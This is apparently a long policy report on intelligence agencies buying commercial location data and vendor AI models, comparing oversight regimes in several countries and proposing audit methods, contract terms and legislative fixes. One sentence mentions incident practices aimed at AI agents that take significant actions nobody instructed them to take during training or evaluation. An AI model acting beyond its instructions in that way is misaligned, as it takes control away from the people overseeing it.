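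Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) can inspect the intelligence agencies' premises, documents and systems without restriction, but it has more difficulty auditing their use of data held by vendors. In its 2024 annual report, IPCO wrote that auditing access to third-party data might often be "technically impossible or highly undesirable for operational security reasons", because the agencies do not want to leave a record of the people who interest them. The warrants for this access came into use in April 2025, and IPCO promised to describe how they work in its next annual report, due at the end of 2026. The British rules look strong, but there is little public evidence so far of how they work in practice.

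The campaign group Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published on 3 November 2026, is far more critical. It argues that British agencies are using AI "with few guardrails or consequences", probably to summarise and translate material, map relationships, predict movements and pick out targets. It cites a 2021 press report that the government had hired Amazon's cloud business to host the agencies' data. Privacy International says the agencies can claim exemptions from safeguards in data protection, human rights and equality law, and that the Investigatory Powers Act leaves serious gaps. It wants Parliament to ban some uses of AI, especially in automated decisions.

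The group acknowledges that it had to rely on limited public information and on assumptions drawn from other countries, so its report is better evidence about the law than about what the agencies do. "Few guardrails" also understates the judges' role in approving datasets, though the criticism is stronger when applied to the models themselves. A warrant for a dataset limits which data the model may use, but an agency could obey it and still rely on a model that is wrong 99 times in 100.

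### Germany and Canada

German law has no equivalent of the British warrants. In November 2025 the research service of the Bundestag, the German parliament, examined whether any existing provision allows the intelligence services to buy personal data from advertising databases. It considered three and found none that clearly met the constitutional court's standards, according to Interface.

The researchers rejected an argument like the one American agencies rely on. In their view, a broker's willingness to sell does not make the purchase less intrusive, because the broker took no part in the communications that produced the data. They added that unlawful collection earlier in the supply chain could make the intrusion worse, perhaps enough to make the purchase impermissible. Their paper is nonbinding advice to members of parliament, and they had no reliable figures on how often German agencies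 buy such data.

According to the explanatory notes to a 2023 amendment of the law on the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, the rules on sharing public information also apply to data bought from large advertising databases. German law therefore addresses the sharing of bought data but does not clearly allow anyone to buy it.

In May 2026 Germany's federal data protection commissioner reported that the BND processes large volumes of data affecting many Germans, and that its legal basis for doing so is open to doubt. The commissioner did not say what data this was. Interface thinks the BND very likely bought it, but that is a guess.

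Canada regulates datasets by type. Since 2019 its security service, CSIS, has needed a federal judge's authorisation to keep a dataset mainly about Canadians, and the approval of the Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge, to keep one mainly about foreigners. Publicly available datasets need neither, so CSIS has a reason to classify what it buys as public. A 2024 review of these rules by the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA), which examines CSIS's work afterwards, addressed the need to ensure that "public" datasets contain nothing in which people reasonably expect privacy. Under that test, which resembles the British one, a dataset would not count as public just because it was for sale.

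### Comparing the regimes

Interface's respondents were anonymous, so it is unclear from the survey which country's overseer receives notice of contracts. The table is therefore based on published rules and findings, and includes the United States for comparison.

| Country | Approval before purchase | Notice of contracts to the overseer | Access to vendor-hosted data | Public reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
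| Netherlands | No independent approval; a minister sets the access level before use | No published duty; the CTIVD is told each bulk dataset's access level | No specific rules | Detailed reports on lawfulness, with few details of purchases |
| Norway | Follows the procedures for open information | No published duty | No specific rules known | The EOS Committee disclosed the purchases, but not the sellers |
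| United Kingdom | None for the purchase; a judge approves the warrant before use | No published duty; the judge sees the warrant application | Warrant required; IPCO may be unable to audit searches | Yearly; first account of the new warrants due at the end of 2026 |
| Germany | No specific rules | No specific rules | No specific rules | No report that clearly identifies a purchase |
| Canada | None for the purchase; a judge or commissioner approves keeping non-public datasets | No published duty | NSIRA can demand the agencies' records, not the companies' | Review of the dataset regime published in 2024 |
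| United States | The agency's own head or a delegate, for sensitive data | No routine notice to inspectors general | Through a contract term or subpoena | Every two years, from ODNI |

An American inspector general with a subpoena is more likely to get a vendor's records than most of these overseers are. The British judge gets involved much earlier, while an agency's request can still be refused. None of the six countries clearly combines the power to subpoena vendors with review by a judge at that early stage.

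### Webloc in Hungary

At least three Hungarian intelligence services have used Webloc since 2022, according to research published in April 2026 by the Citizen Lab and the investigative outlet VSquare. Interface calls this finding the first proof that security agencies in an EU country systematically use location data from the advertising industry. Researchers and journalists revealed the purchases, and no Hungarian oversight body took part in Interface's survey.

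VSquare also reported that the Hungarian services wanted to build a similar system of their own. Rules written only for contracts and vendors would not cover such a system, so overseers would need powers that apply to the data itself, as the Dutch access levels do.

Austria's interior ministry has bought Tangles, a Penlink platform with a location add-on called Webloc. The government has declined to tell researchers and opposition politicians whether it uses Webloc.

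## How could vendor-supplied models be audited?

To find out whether a vendor's model gives correct answers, someone has to secure the right records before the agency buys the product, test the model before analysts rely on it, and keep checking it for as long as they use it. A British warrant limits which data an agency may run through a model, and an American inspector general can subpoena a vendor's records, but neither is a test of the model's accuracy.

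GAO published an AI accountability framework in June 2021, after a forum with experts from government, industry and non-profit groups. For each practice, it lists questions an auditor should ask and evidence to collect. *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security* (2024), from the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute, sets out a method centred on a "system card", a template of about eight pages. According to *Assurance of third party AI systems for national security*, a summary by the trade association techUK, the template guides suppliers and customers on how to document an AI system.

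British agencies need some way to audit vendors' models because they cannot keep up with AI without industry's skills and money, as Powell and Oswald (2024) explain in *AI Assurance for UK National Security*. When a company does the design work, the agency can observe less of it directly.

Neither GAO's framework nor the card is binding. Agencies and watchdogs have tried many of the steps on chatbots, target-spotting software or bulk datasets, but nobody appears to have publicly applied all of them to a single intelligence product.

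### Before the agency signs

An agency buying the platform from the shipyard search, which holds phone locations and ranks devices that travel together, has the most influence over the vendor before it signs. Afterwards the vendor can charge for every extra right or refuse it. Interface wants lawmakers to regulate purchases before signing, particularly when an agency and a company are testing a new technology together, as in the analysts' free trial. It also suggests that overseers, who have few staff, consider using AI tools to review contracts before signature. They would first need to receive the drafts, and almost none of the bodies Interface surveyed even hear about new contracts.

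A reviewer should start by checking where the data came from. Under GAO's framework, an auditor collects provenance records, interviews the people who manage the data, and examines samples of the training data to see whether they are accurate and represent the right population. For the shipyard platform, the auditor should check both the locations that analysts search and the data on which the vendor trained its model. The vendor should name every company that supplies the locations and produce evidence that phone users consented. The Citizen Lab could not establish this for Webloc from outside, but a customer could make it a condition of payment and find out before paying if the vendor does not know.

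The contract then has to contain the rights on which the later checks depend. For this product, the agency would need at least:

- a copy of every search record, delivered often and in a form that other software can read;
- permission to test the model before and after the award, and to show the results to inspectors general and other agencies;
- notice before the vendor changes the model or its data sources, with the old version still available for comparison;
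- access for an inspector general, or another body that the government names, to the vendor's staff and its suppliers' records;
- preservation of old model versions and logs for a fixed period after the contract ends.

Ordinary agencies already have to do some of this. The White House budget office's 2025 guidance on buying AI, which GAO summarises, directs them to include terms on data ownership, intellectual property and privacy in their contracts. The guidance does not cover national security systems, so an intelligence agency may follow it but does not have to. The General Services Administration included such terms in its contracts for USAi, a platform that gives federal staff access to several companies' chatbots, to limit vendors' access to what staff type. Those terms protect the government's data, but an auditor also needs terms that give the government access to the vendor's records.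 GAO describes no contract that grants all the rights listed above.

### Before analysts rely on the answers

Under the same guidance, agencies should test a model with data that they choose, that the vendor cannot see, and that resembles the data the system will process in use. A vendor that has seen the test can tune its model to pass.

The hard part of auditing the shipyard platform is knowing the right answers. Old cases help only if investigators eventually learned whether two people knew each other. The agency could also ask volunteers to carry test phones, loaded with common apps, for a month. Some would travel together and some would only eat at the same canteen, and the agency would know which. It could then count how many real companions the model finds and how many pairs of strangers it links. Twenty volunteers make only 190 pairs, which is too few to measure how often a rare error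 occurs but enough to expose a model that links everyone who eats lunch in the same place.

A model with a low overall error rate can still make many errors on some demographic groups, so GAO suggests testing accuracy separately for each group. It gives the example of face recognition, which tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found generally performs better on lighter-skinned men than on darker-skinned women.

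The same can happen with names. Suppose the agency tests the software that attaches names to phones on 10,000 people whose correct matches it knows. The software picks the wrong person nine times among the 9,000 people whose names have one usual English spelling, and 20 times among the 1,000 whose names come from Arabic or Russian and have several spellings. The vendor can truthfully report an error rate of about 0.3 per cent, but the rate for the smaller group is 2 per cent, 20 times that of the larger group. An agency that studies foreign threats will also look up people in the smaller group far more than one time in ten, so its real error rate will be well above the vendor's figure.

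Agencies may not know who belongs to which group. One participant in GAO's forum suggested estimating race and ethnicity from surnames and neighbourhoods. An intelligence agency that did this to check whether its software was fair would be creating information about Americans that ODNI's policy treats as sensitive. An outside tester could hold those details instead and give the agency only the error rates.

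Some agencies test AI products before committing to them. Officials on Maven, the NGA's target-spotting programme, told GAO that they gave several AI vendors relatively small contracts to try out their products before making larger purchases. The General Services Administration runs a set of reliability tests before it awards multi-year USAi contracts. GAO does not say whether either agency's tests measured errors by group.

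General-purpose tests are a poor substitute for testing a model on the task an agency will use it for. NIST officials told GAO that well-defined, universal tests for AI do not exist because the products vary so much. In July 2026 NIST announced a platform that grades models on exclusive data in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Exclusive data keeps vendors from seeing the questions in advance, but a good grade in one of those areas would not show whether a model can tell colleagues from people who only share a canteen.

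### The testing methods that the government has ordered

At the start of 2026, DIA was still asking industry how to test AI. It published a request for information (RFI) on AI test, evaluation, verification, and validation (TEVV) on 12 January with a deadline of 6 February, according to Intelligence Community News' *DIA releases AI TEVV RFI*. DIA later moved the deadline to 19 February because of a government shutdown and snow.

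In its public *Artificial Intelligence Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEVV) Capability Request for Information* (2026), the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) said it wanted standard measures that would make sense to the leaders who authorise a system as well as to engineers. It wanted one approach for the whole agency, with room for missions that need special tests, and the ability to test systems on networks at different classification levels. It was particularly interested in automation, so that testing could continue for as long as a system was in use.

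A request for information does not commit an agency to anything, and DIA does not appear to have announced the results of this one. The request still suggests that DIA lacked a mature testing operation, since an agency with one would not need to ask. DIA wrote about accuracy, reliability and "ethical and legal standards", but it did not mention Americans' data, error rates by group or sharing test results with inspectors general. DIA was also asking the industry that sells AI to help design the tests. That is hard to avoid when industry has most of the expertise, but it is a good reason for the government to write and keep the test questions itself.

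In May, the Pentagon and ODNI requested proposals for an "evaluation harness" and for benchmarks that the government defines, according to Jamison (2026, *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework*). The harness is software that runs the same tests on any vendor's model.

In NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of 5 June, President Trump told the Pentagon, acting through the NSA's director, and the Director of National Intelligence to produce standard methods for testing national security AI. They had until 3 October to send the methods to two White House officials for review, with publication to follow only "where appropriate".

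No published version of the methods appears to exist two months after the deadline. Officials may have missed the deadline, may still be reviewing the methods, or may have decided to keep them secret. The memorandum contains few details about the methods, but it requires them to cover "conformity verification and sustainment of high-security AI systems", which seems to mean checking that a system matches its specification and continues to do so.

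Elsewhere in the memorandum, the president set reliability, robustness, steerability and controllability as the goals for national security AI. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025), by Apollo Research, a lab that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, had already offered the Pentagon and ODNI a roadmap for strengthening two similar qualities, reliability and governability. These goals mostly concern whether a model does what its operator wants. The memorandum defines reliability as performing "as required", so a reliability test would count false flags only if somebody had set a requirement for them, and a model could pass tests of this kind and still wrongly rank the owner of the Ohio phone.

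### Sampling the search log

The search log is the best evidence of how analysts use the product. Interface wants overseers to receive comprehensive logs, review them regularly and demand more detail when the entries are too thin.

Suppose analysts ran 100,000 searches on the shipyard platform in a year. An inspector general's auditor cannot read them all, so she draws a random sample and checks whether each sampled search had a valid case, the necessary approval and a stated reason that fits.

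Suppose also that one search in 100 is improper. The chance that a randomly chosen search is proper is 0.99, so the chance that all *n* searches in the sample are proper is 0.99ⁿ. The auditor wants no more than a 5 per cent chance of missing every improper search:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

She therefore needs to check 299 searches to have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one improper search. The size of the log hardly matters if it is much larger than the sample, so 299 would also be enough for a log of a million searches. At 20 minutes each, the 299 checks would take one person about 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks.

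An auditor might as well read a small log in full. ATF ran only 341 searches on Webloc. If three of them had been improper, an auditor would have had to sample 215 at random to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

If the auditor finds no improper searches in a sample of 299, she can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the logged searches are improper. In a log of 100,000, nearly 1,000 could still be improper. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, she would need a sample of 2,995 with no improper searches.

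The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every improper search in her sample, but an analyst who looks up a former wife can make the search look legitimate by entering a real case number. If the auditor spots only half of the improper searches in her sample, she needs 598 entries to have the same chance of catching one.

It also assumes the log is complete, which is a more serious problem. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 improper searches went through a trial account that the log does not cover. The log would then hold 100 improper searches among 99,100, and a sample of 299 would have only about a 26 per cent chance of including one. If all 1,000 went through the trial account, the auditor would report no improper searches, however large the sample.

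She should therefore test the log before she samples it. She could ask trusted staff to run known searches at random times, then check that each one appears. If the system fails to record one search in ten, 29 planted searches give her a 95 per cent chance of noticing. Planted searches go through the normal route, so they will not reveal a forgotten trial account. To find one, she needs the vendor's list of the agency's accounts and its count of the agency's queries, to compare with the log. Even a complete log will not reliably show who ran each search if staff share passwords, as they did at DHS.

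Random samples are also a bad way to catch one offender. If the DHS employee who tracked coworkers had run a dozen such searches in a log of 100,000, a random sample of 299 searches would have had less than a 4 per cent chance of including any of them. A filter for searches centred on the homes of the agency's own staff would have found them much faster. An auditor needs random samples to estimate how common abuse is and filters like this one to find particular abusers.

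### When the product changes

GAO advises agencies to decide in advance how much a model's performance may drift, record what their monitoring finds, and document any corrections. Participants in a GAO forum also wanted vendors and agencies to give outside assessors change logs.

General Services Administration officials told GAO that they run the leading models on USAi through the same performance tests over time, partly to find out whether new versions justify their often much higher prices. Repeat testing can therefore help an agency decide what to buy, and that benefit may be the easiest way to persuade it to start.

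NSPM-11 also helps here, perhaps unintentionally, because a contracting officer could cite its rule against material changes without government approval to demand notice of every significant update. The rule does not cover a vendor that adds poor location data, which changes what analysts see without modifying the model, so a notice clause should name data sources too.

When an update arrives, the agency should run the old and new versions on the same large set of cases. Suppose the test set contains 10,000 people who are not targets, and the update doubles the false-flag rate from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. The old version would flag about 10 people and the new one about 20. Even if the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in ten. With 100,000 people, the counts would be about 100 and 200, a gap that chance would almost never produce.

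Incident reporting is less developed than testing. In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA (the government's civilian cyber security agency) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which lists ten voluntary practices for AI developers, including keeping evidence, notifying the government and sharing information with the public. The practices mainly concern AI agents that take significant actions nobody instructed them to take while a company is training or evaluating them. That would not cover the shipyard model linking the wrong people, or an analyst telling it to track a former wife.

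The White House defined "AI incident response" in NSPM-11 to cover malfunctions, attacks and data spills, but the term appears nowhere else in the public text, so a contract would have to specify what the vendor must report. For the shipyard platform, that should include wrong identifications, searches that bypassed the log, and any regulator's finding that a supplier collected its data unlawfully. Venntel should have told its government customers about its problems with consent before the FTC made them public.

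### Inspection by an outside body

An agency could carry out all of these checks itself, but it would then be judging its own purchase. An outside inspector needs legal access, security clearance and enough technical skill to rerun a test.

Interface proposes letting overseers enter every system and storage location and compel companies to provide information. It also calls for a mandatory inventory that includes databases on vendors' servers. Without one, inspectors could use their other powers only on systems they happened to hear about.

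In a 2024 essay for Just Security, Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center and Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union proposed the PCLOB as the model for an independent overseer of AI in national security. Such an overseer should have the board's freedom to choose its own subjects, but it would need more than the board's limited powers. It would need a remit that covers all intelligence work, its own subpoena power, engineers on its staff, and a rule that lets the staff continue inspections when seats are empty. Legislation alone may not protect its members from dismissal, since the courts are still deciding how far a president's power to remove such officials extends.

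Britain's Investigatory Powers Act requires the Investigatory Powers Commissioner to have a Technology Advisory Panel. The panel advises the Commissioner and ministers on how new technology affects surveillance powers and how to use those powers with less intrusion. A panel like this could help inspectors decide what to ask about a ranking model, but its role is advisory, so someone else would have to test the model.

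The Dutch committee CTIVD came closest to a full inspection when it searched the intelligence services' own systems, but it examined how the services handled data and did not measure how often a model was wrong.

Private firms could do some of the testing. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* gives independent assessors a particularly important role in verifying AI products, but there may not be enough of them for defence and security work. Knack, Shute and Ashurst (2026), in *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, found that a range of factors limit both the supply of AI assurance and the demand for it. techUK's *Growing the UK's AI assurance market in defence and security* lists skills gaps, barriers to sharing information, slow procurement and a lack of long-term funding among them. An assessor has a reason to be lenient if the vendor pays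 it and can replace it, so the government should choose and pay the assessor.

### Five objections

The most immediate objection is cost, and skilled staff are harder to find than money. The Pentagon's office for the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). In June, GAO warned that staff cuts would make it difficult for the office that oversees weapons testing to do its work. The UK government's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security* lists the need for expertise and organisational capacity as a limitation of CETaS's approach.

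Money for audits is easier to find than people to do them. The Army told GAO that it had rejected a proposal for AI in one type of combat vehicle that would have cost more than $500 million a year in licence fees alone. A dozen testers would cost a tiny fraction of a budget that size. Agencies can also share test results, although each should still test on its own data, because a model that works on satellite images of ports may fail on phones. Because testers are scarce, agencies have good reason to audit a few high-stakes products thoroughly and run only simple checks on the rest.

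Audits on a vendor's computers pose a serious secrecy risk because, as IPCO warned, they could leave a record of the people who interest the agencies. An agency can avoid most of this risk by logging searches on its own systems as analysts type them. Cleared auditors can then read the log inside the agency, and the vendor has to supply only account lists and query counts, which it already holds. Publishing totals is less risky than publishing individual cases. DIA, for example, did itself no obvious harm when it disclosed how rarely it searched its American phone data.

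Officials who want AI quickly will object to any step that delays it, and they can cite NSPM-11. The backlog at the FBI's ethics council shows that review can become a bottleneck, though much of that delay came from a pause in the council's decisions. Automated tests would be much faster once someone had assembled the test cases, and both DIA and the Pentagon are looking for such tools. Testing is also seldom the slowest part of a purchase. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that an ordinary contract can take two years to award.

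Vendors will say that audits expose their trade secrets, but most of the checks here need only a model's inputs and outputs, its version number and the log. Participants in GAO's forum wanted outside assessors to receive a copy of the model or its code, though an auditor of the shipyard platform would rarely need either. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, calls for arrangements that would let outsiders examine sensitive models while guarding against theft.

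The vendor's list of data suppliers is harder to audit, because it may be commercially valuable and testing the model won't reveal it. The UK government acknowledges that suppliers may be reluctant to share everything with their customer. An agency can still refuse to buy from a vendor that withholds the list. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in a dispute over two contract terms, which suggests it has enough leverage to insist on a term that lets an inspector general see where the data came from.

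The hardest objection to answer is that audits become a formality, because this has already happened. CBP's privacy assessment repeated its suppliers' assurances about consent, and DHS supervisors did not review the logs they had. A system card that relies on the supplier's answers could easily become a formality too. GAO recommends documenting tests well enough for an outsider to reproduce the results, but this helps only if an outsider does so. A contract could also set a false-flag rate above which the agency must stop using the model, so that a bad result has an automatic consequence.

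Even then, an office that badly wants a product can choose an easy test or set a generous limit. The people who write the test should therefore not report to the buyers, and the auditor should publish how many systems it examined and how many failed. If none ever fails, the tests may be too easy.

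## What has Congress proposed, and which gaps would each bill close?

No law requires an intelligence agency to test a vendor's model or to give an inspector general the vendor's search records, so an agency that does both this year can stop next year. Congress could make these checks mandatory, but most of the bills on purchased data instead address whether an agency should need a judge's permission.

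### The bill that passed the House

The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act most directly addresses the sale of commercial data to intelligence agencies. Wyden introduced it in the Senate in 2021, and the House passed a version on 17 April 2024 by 219 votes to 199. The Senate did not take up the House's bill, which expired when that Congress ended in January 2025. No version appears to have passed either chamber since.

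The bill would bar law-enforcement and intelligence agencies from giving anything of value for certain records about people in the United States and Americans abroad. It covers records from a person's phone or other device, from an online account, or from a company that carries or stores communications, so it would apply to both phone location data and the netflow data that the NSA buys. To get such records from a broker, an agency would need the same kind of court order or warrant it would need to get them from a phone company.

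Under this bill, the agency in the shipyard search could keep buying the locations of foreign phones, but not those of the Ohio phone. The two arrive together, and although a vendor could remove phones that are in the United States before delivery, it could not easily remove an American's phone at a foreign shipyard, because an advertising number does not show its owner's nationality. The bill would leave the Attorney General to write procedures for records that an agency acquires by mistake, and much of the bill's effect would depend on how strict those procedures were.

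The bill would probably not cover some of what agencies buy, such as number-plate sightings and property deeds, which do not come from a phone, an account or a communications company. An agency's lawyer might argue that the bill does not cover a free trial because the agency gives the vendor nothing of value, though the vendor hopes to gain a customer. It is even harder to tell whether the bill covers a model trained on Americans' locations, because the bill was not written with such models in mind and a company could sell one without handing over anyone's records.

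The bill also adds no checks on the purchases that would remain lawful. An inspector general would have no better access to the logs for the foreign phones than they have today.

### The fight over section 702

Reformers have long hoped to attach a ban on data purchases to the renewal of section 702 of FISA, the warrantless programme for collecting foreigners' communications. The section expires unless Congress renews it, so a bill to renew it has a better chance than most privacy bills. Wyden and Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, tried this in November 2023 with the Government Surveillance Reform Act. It would have renewed section 702, required a warrant to search the collected communications for Americans, and barred agencies from buying Americans' data without going to court. The bill did not pass, and in April 2024 Congress renewed the section for two years after a House amendment to add a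 warrant rule failed in a 212–212 tie.

The two warrant proposals protect different data. Suppose the American who owns the Ohio phone emailed a shipyard manager whose account the NSA was monitoring under section 702. A warrant rule for section 702 would require an FBI agent to get a judge's approval before searching for that email by the American's name. It would not protect the phone's location data, which the government bought. Members of Congress also treat the two proposals differently, since the House voted to ban purchases only five days after the tied vote on the section 702 rule.

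When the section came up for renewal again in 2026, President Trump asked Congress to renew it without changes. Tom Cotton, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the Senate intelligence committee, backed a "simple, clean extension", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Demand for Clean US Spy Law Renewal Splits Top Lawmakers* (2026). Congress could not agree on one and passed a ten-day extension in April to give itself more time.

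On 29 April the House approved a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191. ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026) describes two changes in the bill, heavier criminal penalties for abuse and written statements from the FBI for searches related to information collected on Americans. Neither concerned purchased data. The Senate declined to take up the bill, and both chambers instead agreed to another extension, to 12 June (The Washington Times, 2026).

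The June votes went worse for the government. Seven Republican senators joined Democrats to block a renewal on 5 June, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). Six days later, a last attempt in the House, which needed a two-thirds majority, failed 198 to 218. Thomas Massie, one of 19 Republicans who voted no, wrote that his party's leaders should add a warrant requirement if they wanted those votes (*House Rejects Bill To Renew Warrantless Spy Powers*, 2026). The 218 votes against the bill were not necessarily all for privacy reform. CBS News' *House to take up last-minute extension of key FISA spy power* (2026) reported beforehand that an uproar over Bill Pulte, Trump's choice for acting Director of National Intelligence, could doom the bill.

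Section 702 lapsed on 12 June, but collection did not stop. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that orders the surveillance court had already issued remain valid until they expire. Members of Congress and their aides have said that in March the court approved a year of collection, which the Brennan Center calculates can continue until 17 March 2027. Companies that refuse to cooperate risk fines of $250,000 a day, according to Michigan Public (2026). If Congress has not acted when the court's approval runs out, the government will generally need an individual order for each target.

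The lapse does not restrict purchases and could make them more attractive. An analyst who can no longer get a foreign target's messages from an American company may look at what brokers have on him. On 6 June, Cotton and Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate judiciary committee, asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the agencies identify other ways of collecting on the same targets, and to draft an executive order "if necessary". The Congressional Research Service describes the letter without mentioning commercial data, but buying such data is one of the few alternatives that require neither court approval nor a new executive order.

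In November, the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the CIA's director asked Congress to restore section 702. Some members of both parties wanted to do this in the annual defence bill, before the new Congress takes office in January. Baratta expects the incoming Democratic majority to be more willing to reform the law (*Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, 2026). The campaign group Demand Progress and 26 other organisations wrote to congressional leaders on 12 November to oppose the plan. In their letter, they asked for a warrant rule and an end to purchases from data brokers (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, 2026). Jason Pye of the Due Process Institute called renewing section 702 without both changes "incomprehensible" (Demand Progress, *Privacy Advocates to Congress*, 2026).

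The dispute over renewing FISA has not ended. The 8 December text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has nine divisions. None is named for FISA, though a renewal could be in the intelligence division or the one for "Other Matters".

### The intelligence bill for 2027

Congress also passes a yearly bill to authorise the intelligence agencies' spending, usually as part of the defence bill. The Senate intelligence committee approved its version for fiscal 2027, S. 4615, on 20 May by 14 votes to 3. According to the committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the bill has eleven sections on AI and none on the purchase of personal data.

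Section 705 would help overseers most. It would require the Director of National Intelligence to report any novel use of AI to the intelligence committees before an agency deploys it. At present the committees might never learn that a model ranked the owner of the Ohio phone. Under section 705 they could learn about the ranking tool in time to object. But the agencies would presumably decide what counts as novel, and they might not count a second vendor's version of the same tool. The committee's summary also does not mention error rates, so members could learn that a tool exists without learning how often it is wrong.

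Other AI sections address related issues but not this problem. Section 703 would order a review of how agencies label intelligence that AI generated or modified. Section 704 would open a test-bed at the NSA's AI Security Center to outside researchers, but for security research, which mostly tests whether someone can attack or subvert a model. Section 711 would ban models that have generated child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of adults without their consent, unless the agency adds safeguards or the provider fixes the fault. That ban is a useful precedent because if Congress can make a purchase depend on one fault in a vendor's model, it could also make one depend on the model's false-flag rate.

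The committee also encouraged agencies to evaluate voice-based risk assessment tools for vetting contractors, informants and staff. Nearly all the people screened would be honest, so most of the flags could be wrong, as with the model that screened 10 million people. The committee did not ask agencies to measure how many flags are wrong before relying on the tools, though a competent evaluation would include that measurement.

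Section 506, one of the bill's strictest privacy rules, would prohibit the Office of Intelligence and Analysis at DHS from collecting any information on US persons, whether or not AI is involved. Five Republicans on the committee, including Cotton, cited the office's work on domestic terrorism as the reason. The office uses CLEAR to check identities, so the rule could end some of its purchases. Its lawyers might argue that looking up a name in a vendor's database is not "collecting", and the final text should settle that question. The rule would apply to only one of the 18 elements of the intelligence community, so it would not restrict the FBI.

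Section 602 would put into law the procedures for "unmasking", in which an official asks an agency to reveal the name of an American whom a report has left anonymous. The section's title refers to "nonpublicly available information", but the agencies count purchasable data as public, so a name that came from a broker might not get the same protection as one from a wiretap.

Other provisions of the bill would weaken existing checks. One would abolish the statutory office of the intelligence community's chief data officer, although ODNI's panel wanted data officers to help trace purchased data through the agencies' systems. Another would end Senate confirmation for the general counsels of the CIA and ODNI, which Wyden opposes in his minority views. Lawyers like these decide whether a purchase needs a warrant, and ODNI's general counsel is on the team that receives the agencies' yearly reports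 on sensitive purchases.

Wyden also tried to restore a provision from the previous year's bill that would have barred companies from working for the intelligence agencies while selling the location data of intelligence officers. The committee rejected his amendment by nine votes to eight, with every Republican against it and every Democrat, plus the independent Angus King, in favour. The provision was meant to protect intelligence officers, but it might also have protected the public. A broker cannot tell which phones belong to CIA staff, and the CIA would be very unlikely to give it a list, so the easiest way to comply would have been to stop selling the locations of phones in the United States.

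The committee also refused to consider two amendments Wyden had filed to the bill's classified annex, saying they were late. The amendments dealt with activities about which he has "deep concerns" but which he cannot publicly describe, so the public does not know whether they involve commercial data.

The House intelligence committee approved its own bill in July, emphasising AI, open-source intelligence and oversight (Vance (2026), in *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT*). The final version in the defence bill may therefore differ from the Senate's. The House's bill for the previous year had sections on duplicate data purchases and on vendors' support to clandestine activities, though these may not be in the act that Trump signed in December 2025. A rule against duplicate purchases saves money, but it would not require an agency to tell an inspector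 general about its first purchase.

### The case against a warrant rule

Officials who oppose a warrant rule first argue that the data is valuable, as both Patel and ODNI's panel have said. Supporters of a warrant can accept this, since wiretaps are valuable too and the government still needs a court's approval for those it places on Americans. Public evidence of how valuable purchased data is remains thin. The government has said that more than 60 per cent of the President's daily intelligence briefing relies on section 702, but it does not appear to have given a similar figure for commercial data.

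Speed is a better argument, partly because requiring probable cause could block an inquiry as well as slow it. An analyst often uses bought data at the beginning, when she has a place or a pattern but no suspect. She cannot show probable cause against the owner of the Ohio phone until she knows that the phone was at the shipyard, and she may never learn that if she needs probable cause to search the data.

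This objection is strong if the rule covers every search but much weaker if it covers only Americans. The analyst could still search the area around a foreign shipyard and see the foreign phones there. A device that is usually in Ohio overnight could appear as a masked entry, and she would need a judge's approval only to trace it to a home. The judge would have to accept less than proof of a crime, perhaps reasonable suspicion of a link to the sanctions case, or the rule would block the leads that officials worry about losing. Congress could also copy FISA's emergency provision, which lets the Attorney General approve surveillance first and apply to the court within seven days.

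Courts could probably handle the work, judging by the number of searches. DIA seldom searched its American phone data. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* reports that the FBI's searches for Americans in section 702 data fell 94 per cent, from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, after the bureau tightened its own rules and Congress wrote them into law. The 2025 figure is about 20 searches a day, which would still be a heavy load for a court that now hears far fewer applications. The drop shows that the FBI's job did not require the earlier volume, though it does not prove that the FBI lost nothing by searching less. The 2025 figure was also about a third higher than the 2024 figure, an increase that ODNI described as slight.

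The remaining argument is that adversaries can buy the same data. Moultrie made it to Wyden on the Pentagon's behalf, and the Biden White House made it against the House's bill in April 2024. The White House objected that the bill would restrict American agencies while foreign governments and private companies kept their access, so Americans would gain no real privacy.

Americans would gain something, because China cannot put an Ohio resident on a US watchlist, refuse him a security clearance or send an FBI agent to his door. Moultrie's argument has also weakened since he made it. In 2024 Congress barred data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data, including precise locations, to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and companies they control. The Justice Department added broader restrictions in 2025. A foreign service can still use a front company or steal the data. If the concern is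 what adversaries can buy, the natural remedy is to limit sales to everyone, which Wyden's amendment on contractors would have done to a small extent. The committee's report gives no reason for the nine votes against the amendment.

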